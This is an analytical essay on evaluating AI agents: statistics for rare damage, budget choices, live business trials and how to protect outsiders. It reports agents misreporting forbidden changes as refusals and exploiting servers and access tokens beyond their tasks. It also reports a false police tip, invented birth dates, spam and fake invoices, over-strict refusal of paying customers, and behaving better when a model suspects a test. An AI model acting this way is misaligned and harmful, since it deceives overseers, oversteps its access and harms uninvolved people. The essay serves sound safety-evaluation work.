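In the confirmatory test, no task caused damage every time. The held-out models produced 42 damaging runs across five pairs, and the worst pair had damage in 12 of 16 runs. This rules out certain failure for those pairs, but with only five, Khurdi calculates that up to 45% of damaging pairs in a wider population could still fail every time. The tasks were also built to produce damage some of the time, so the results don't measure how common such damage is in ordinary work.

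Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs but wrote that it had refused. A grader that read only the agent's messages would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals. Khurdi had expected this pattern to be general, but the results from the held-out models didn't support that. None of gpt-oss-120b's 12 damaging runs on the task included a refusal, and only one of DeepSeek V3.2's four did.

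The danger of a single mistake is a good reason to run each task more than once, since one attempt can't show whether a wrong action will recur. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that MedAgentBench instead allows only one attempt per task because one wrong action can matter clinically.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent causes damage in a share p of independent runs, the chance that k runs all miss it is

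(1 − p)ᵏ

Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, or about 16%. At that rate, an evaluator who does one run has an 84% chance of seeing no damage. With four runs the chance is still about half, and it takes 18 to bring it below 5%. The 16% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3% to 32.8%. The evaluator would need only 8 runs at the top of that range but about 55 at the bottom.

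| Damage rate | Chance that one run misses it | Runs needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 16% | 84% | 18 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper bound when no damage appears. The largest damage rate that would still produce n clean runs 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

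Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. After 60 clean runs, the bound is about 5%, or 50 damaging runs in 1,000. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. Each average on Vending-Bench 2 comes from five runs, and if all five were clean, the bound would be 45%.

An upper bound on the rate of damaging runs shouldn't be compared directly with an estimate of that rate. An agent with 60 clean runs has a bound of 5%, and another with two damaging runs in 1,000 has an estimated rate of 0.2%, but the first agent has had less testing and isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also covers how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and for how long. If the grader never checks outgoing email, 60 clean runs are no evidence about leaked files, and if each run covers a week,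 they are little evidence about damage that takes a month to develop.

### The chance that every run is safe

Users often want to know whether an agent will stay safe over many repetitions. Khurdi calls this chance safe^k and estimates it as Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k, but counts the s of n runs without damage instead of the successes:

safe^k = C(s,k) / C(n,k)

Claude Opus 4.6 had 27 safe runs out of 32, which gives an estimated 13% chance that ten runs would all be safe. Raising 27/32 to the tenth power gives 18% instead. Milletarì and Kundu show that this simpler method overestimates the chance on average, because it in effect reuses the same observed runs.

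The order of averaging also changes the result. Suppose an agent never causes damage on task A and does so 20% of the time on task B. If a user picks one task at random and repeats it ten times, the chance of no damage is (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55%. If the user picks a task at random for each run, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The usual method averages the tasks' safe^k values, which gives the chance of no damage when the user repeats one task.

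An agent that does nothing gets a perfect safe^k, so Khurdi reports task success beside it. Both measures assume that each run starts in a fresh environment. Measuring the chance of ten safe days in a row in a persistent environment requires runs that each cover all ten days.

### Spending a limited budget

An evaluator with money for 60 runs can repeat one starting state, try many, or save part of the budget for forks. Each choice answers a different question:

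| Use of the budget | What it estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full runs from one starting state | the damage rate from that state | damage that only other states provoke |
| One full run from each of many states | the average damage rate across such states | which states are dangerous |
| Forks from just before a risky decision | the damage rate once the agent gets there | how often it gets there, and earlier damage |

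For the average rate, Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the most efficient number of repeats per task as

R* = √[(μ / σ²) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

Here μ is the average variance between runs of the same task, and σ² is the variance between the tasks' true rates. In the study of 16 models on 99 programming problems, μ/σ² was about 0.28, because models usually either passed all five attempts at a problem or failed all five. If adding a problem takes the same resources as ten runs, the best number of repeats is about 1.7.

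Damage seems to need more repetition. In Khurdi's held-out and exploratory results, runs of the same pair have a correlation of 0.21, which implies a ratio of about 3.7. At the same cost, the formula gives about six repeats. But in a business simulator a new seed costs almost nothing, so one run from each of many seeds gives the most precise average. Repeating a few seeds then shows how much of the variation comes from the agent.

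An evaluator can also choose the number of runs after a trial round. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes running every task a few times, then using the remaining runs on the tasks whose outcomes vary most. This risks missing rare damage, because a task with a 5% damage rate will usually look stable after three runs. Every task that could cause serious harm should therefore get a minimum number of further runs, even if the trial round showed no damage.

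Forks find failures cheaply but can narrow the search. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, saved customer-service conversations before each customer message and restarted them at turns that a language model judged important. They compared 12 full conversations per task with 8 full ones and 4 forks:

| Method | Failures per 100,000 tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
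|---|---|---|
| Full conversations only | 13.6 | 78 |
| With plain forks | 15.1 | 75 |
| With forks and deliberately different customer replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Plain forks found more failures for the money, but in fewer tasks. Changing the customer's replies reversed the drop in tasks. However, the researchers deliberately chose unusual replies, so the resulting failure rate no longer shows how often the agent fails with ordinary customers.

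To turn results from forks into a rate for whole runs, the evaluator has to include the chance of reaching the snapshot. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) explains the general method, which multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. Suppose 8 of 40 simulated years reach a cash crisis, and the evaluator forks each of those eight ten times. If 12 of the 80 forks end in damage, the estimate is

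(8/40) × (12/80) = 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

If the crisis comes on day 300, the 80 forks require about as much simulation as 14 full-year runs. Without forking, finding 12 damaging runs at a 3% rate would take about 400 full-year runs. Each fork needs its own random events, whereas paired replays share the same events to isolate the effect of one decision. Adding forks can't improve the estimate of how often a crisis occurs. With 8 crises in 40 runs, the 95% interval for the crisis rate is about 9% to 36%, so the overall damage rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.3% even if the 15% damage rate among forks were exact. The estimate also leaves out damage that happens without a cash crisis.

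Repeating ordinary runs is impractical when failures are very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure matters if a billion people run agents continuously. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. The paper's method makes failures more common during testing and then corrects for the change, but it estimates the risk from a fixed prompt, which is much simpler than estimating the risk over a year in a changing environment.

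For a persistent evaluation, I would use most of the budget for full runs from different starting states and fork only after those runs have shown which decisions are risky. Forking first means guessing which ones they are.

### Reporting more than the mean

An average can describe a result that no run produced. In an easier version of AhaBench that has no incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned $495 on average. Two of its five runs went bankrupt at −$500, so the other three must have averaged about $1,160. A reader who sees only the $495 would expect a modest, steady profit.

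Evaluators should therefore publish every run's result when there are only a few, and otherwise a measure of spread. They should also report the worst run and the number of runs alongside the mean. Agents with different numbers of runs can't be compared fairly on their worst one, because more runs give an agent more chances to do badly. On average, about 17% of an agent's possible results are worse than the worst of five runs, compared with about 2% for the worst of fifty.

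The time of failure can distinguish agents that lose the same amount. DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro both lost $499 on average in the main version of AhaBench, but Doubao's business lasted about a month longer. For damage, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include the time until the system is safe again. An owner who checks the accounts every Friday needs to know whether an agent usually does damage over several weeks or in a single afternoon.

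## Evaluations in the real world, where nothing can be reset

Repeated simulations can show how often an agent causes damage, but only the kinds of damage the simulation allows. In a live test, the agent deals with real customers, suppliers and websites, so it can meet situations that a simulation's designers didn't think of. However, the evaluator can't repeat a live test from the same starting point.

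Andon Labs helped set up a vending machine run by an AI agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Simulated customers who only decide whether to buy at the listed price would not have exposed this weakness. But with a single machine and no control group, nobody could have said how much of any profit was due to the agent and how much to a good location.

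### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a live test in which agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each on 30 November, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could not approach strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

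All 15 businesses lost money. The results that Andon Labs lists for each business give these totals:

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything. It asked for human help 21 times, would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and spent an average of only $65 on adverts for each one. Faisal reports that it also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too strictly, including a Santa actor whose order it could have delivered in time. An agent that spent nothing would have lost no money and ranked above all 15 businesses.

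Claude Fable 5.2 took $697.91 in revenue, but its best-selling business, which sold printed funeral programmes, also lost the most. That business took $338 from two sales and lost $503 overall. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale, for $128. It promised customers things it did not yet have and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

### What three days can show

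A 77-hour test can show whether an agent is able to open accounts, build a website, buy advertising, make a first sale and follow the rules. It is much weaker evidence of whether the business would eventually have made money. Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench company also lost money in its first month, long before it made a large profit. The funeral business might have learned which adverts worked and stopped paying for the others, but at the rate it was losing money, it had about three more days to do so.

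The 24-hour delivery rule suits a short test because customers receive what they paid for before the test ends. It also rules out many, but not all, businesses whose consequences take longer to appear. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 sold reports that builders need for energy-code permits. If a report contained an error, the builder might find out only when an official rejected it weeks later.

The ranking is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 lost $113 more per business than GPT-6.2 Astra, but with five businesses each, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −$100 to +$325. If losses keep varying this much, an evaluator would need about 30 businesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $100. The agents also chose their own businesses, so the results depend on both the idea and how well the agent managed it. Giving every model the same idea would separate the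 two, but the businesses might then compete for the same customers, and one model's success would lower another's score.

Some of the figures are more informative than the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. Eleven sales at that rate imply roughly 650 clicks, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 3%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The human figure comes from other businesses, though, many of which probably had established products and customer reviews.

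The published losses don't include the cost of running the models, which could be larger than all the other costs. In a similar test by Bottleneck Labs, seven agents spent about $2,800 on model calls and $360 on real-world transactions.

### Businesses that stay open

Some consequences appear only after an agent has been running for a long time. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm, radio stations and physical vending machines. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists problems from these deployments, including agents that lied, colluded, planned badly or gave in to manipulation.

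Early impressions of these businesses differ widely. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the café's first two weeks, when an agent named Mona had a budget and full authority over operations. The San Francisco store had no customers when an SFGate journalist visited, and it was losing money fast. Neither report is strong evidence of how well an agent manages a business. People may visit a café because an AI runs it, and their curiosity could fade within a month. The journalist may have visited the store on a quiet afternoon. Monthly accounts, compared with those of similar human-run businesses nearby, would be better evidence.

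Evaluators can turn the history of a real business into a repeatable test. They save what the agent could see just before an important decision, including its inbox, notes and bank balance. They then run several models from that point, many times each, with all outgoing actions switched off. The sign-up form that asked for a birth date would suit this kind of test. Gemini 4 Neon invented a date twice in the live businesses, which is too few cases to estimate a rate, but an evaluator could run each model on a copy of the form 100 times.

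A test that replays recorded events measures what agents decide but not how others would react to those decisions. If evaluators keep only the dramatic moments, the test will overstate how often an agent misbehaves in a normal week, so they should add a random sample of ordinary decisions. They also need to remove customers' personal details before sharing the material.

### Ordinary tests that reached real websites

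An evaluation can affect the real world even if nobody designed it as a live test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits.

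박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, describes in Korean unintended behaviors that occurred during evaluations of Claude models. In one case, a scientific tool hosted by a university returned an error when Claude Mythos Preview needed it. The model obtained code from the university's server and used a flaw in the software to run its calculation there. In another, a model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. In most cases the agent was trying to finish its task and worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

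Several of these cases came from well-known episodic benchmarks, including OSWorld, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. Resetting the agent's environment after a run does not remove a false tip from a police inbox. Anthropic used the live internet because web-search tasks are hard to simulate realistically, and because its models' scores can be compared with those of other models only if the conditions match.

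Anthropic also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. Repetition makes a simulated test more informative, but on the live internet it also multiplies the harm. If an agent wrongly submits a form in 0.5% of runs, 1,000 runs will produce about five false submissions.

Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved. Outsiders can't easily check its judgment, though, because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. According to 박정환, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every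 day, so an agent that behaves well only with perfect instructions isn't safe to deploy.

A more serious case occurred when UK AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The incident does show that using a simulated target doesn't contain a test if the agent can also reach real targets.

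### Protecting people outside the test

A spending limit is the simplest safeguard. With one, Andon Labs could lose at most about $1,000 per business, unless an agent ran up debts. But a spending limit does not stop an agent from harming other people. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

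None of these people had agreed to take part. Staff can consent before an agent takes over the office shop, but a stranger who gets an invoice can't. Andon Labs' ban on approaching strangers is therefore an important protection. All 12 sales in its test came from people who had clicked on an advert. But buying something doesn't mean agreeing to an experiment, so a live test should tell customers that an AI agent runs the business and how to reach a person.

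The harness can prevent some irreversible damage by holding each outgoing message, invoice or form for a set time, so that a program or person can cancel it. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 spam emails, an average of about 39 an hour. One person would struggle to read them all, but a program could easily flag dozens of near-identical messages to new recipients. Delays also affect the result, since a business that promises same-day delivery can't wait until tomorrow to confirm an order. It makes sense to hold invoices to strangers for longer than replies to existing customers.

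Monitoring can work even faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A live business needs a different monitor, because its agent is supposed to have internet access. An invoice for work that nobody did looks technically the same as a genuine one, so the monitor has to compare it with the orders on record.

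Some incidents will still happen. Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts from July onwards, and the operator of one link-shortening service reported the behaviour independently. Evaluators should therefore review logs during the test, since by the end the damage may have spread, and give outsiders an address for complaints. They should also publish serious incidents along with the scores.

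Before the agent starts, the evaluator should name someone to be responsible for repairs, with the authority to stop the agent and the money to pay refunds. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided all the invoices and disabled the email accounts, but could not undo the worry or wasted time of the people who had received the invoices. The person responsible also has to remain so after the test ends, because a customer may ask for a refund long after hour 77. The evaluator should record every repair by a human, or the agent will seem to have caused less damage than it did.

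### When the model suspects a test

A simulation avoids these dangers, but the agent may recognise that it is in one. According to 新智元's summary of a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper during its year in Vending-Bench 2, including that each product had a base level of sales and a reference price. It interpreted a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question, and it suspected that its trading partners weren't real.

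Claude Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It finished the year with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484. The difference of nearly $6,900 can't all be attributed to suspicion, because Claude Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly, paid 40% more for the same goods and had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks. Some distrust was also reasonable, because suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 do cheat and go out of business.

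In the live businesses, Claude Fable 5.2's revenue and losses imply that it spent about $340 per business, compared with about $280 for Gemini 4 Neon and $90 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It spent the most even though it had been so careful with money in the simulation. This would fit the idea that suspicion made it cautious in the simulation, but the two tests differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

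An agent that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. This doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour, since something else in a run could have influenced both.

An experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It tested models on a coding task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without one line in the prompt telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result covers one artificial environment, and peralice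 calls it very tentative.

Believing that the business is fake may lower both an agent's profit and its rate of misconduct, so the same simulation could underrate its skill and overrate its honesty. Anthropic reports how often such beliefs influence its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

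To measure whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, evaluators can run the same simulated business with and without a statement that it is a test. If the results differ, the score depends on what the model believes. If they match, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the simulation without being told. Changing product names, prices and the usual $500 starting balance would make the simulation harder to recognise. In a live test, a model that has seen many simulations might also mistake a real customer for a simulated one, and the customer would be harmed if the model treated their complaint as a puzzle.

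### From simulation to deployment

Two options fall between testing an agent in a simulation and letting it run a real business. In shadow operation, the agent receives real emails, orders and prices as they arrive, but the harness only records its decisions, and a person continues to run the business. In a limited deployment, the agent's actions take effect within strict limits, for example with ten consenting customers and a maximum refund of $50.

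| Method | Realism | Repeatability | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | limited by the designer's rules | high, with seeds and snapshots | very low if the agent cannot reach real systems |
| Shadow operation | real events, but nobody reacts to the agent | moderate, since evaluators can replay the recorded events | low, mainly leaks of private data |
| Limited deployment | real reactions from a small group | low | limited, but not only to money |
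| Full deployment | highest | lowest | potentially large and irreversible |

Shadow operation tests individual decisions well but can miss their delayed consequences. Suppose the agent would order 100 lamps on Monday, but the manager orders 20. On Tuesday, the agent sees the stock that resulted from the manager's order. The agent's own order never leads to unsold lamps or a cash shortage, so habitually ordering too much doesn't hurt its results. The evaluator could simulate the agent's stock, but would then have to guess how many lamps customers would have bought.

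Limited deployment is the first stage at which an agent has to deal with real people's reactions to its mistakes. It works best for damage that appears quickly and can be repaired, such as a wrong refund. A test lasting a few weeks with a small group of customers can easily miss rare or slow damage, so the evaluator should widen the limits one at a time and be able to stop the agent at each step. The agent should need a person's approval for irreversible actions even after the test has gone well.
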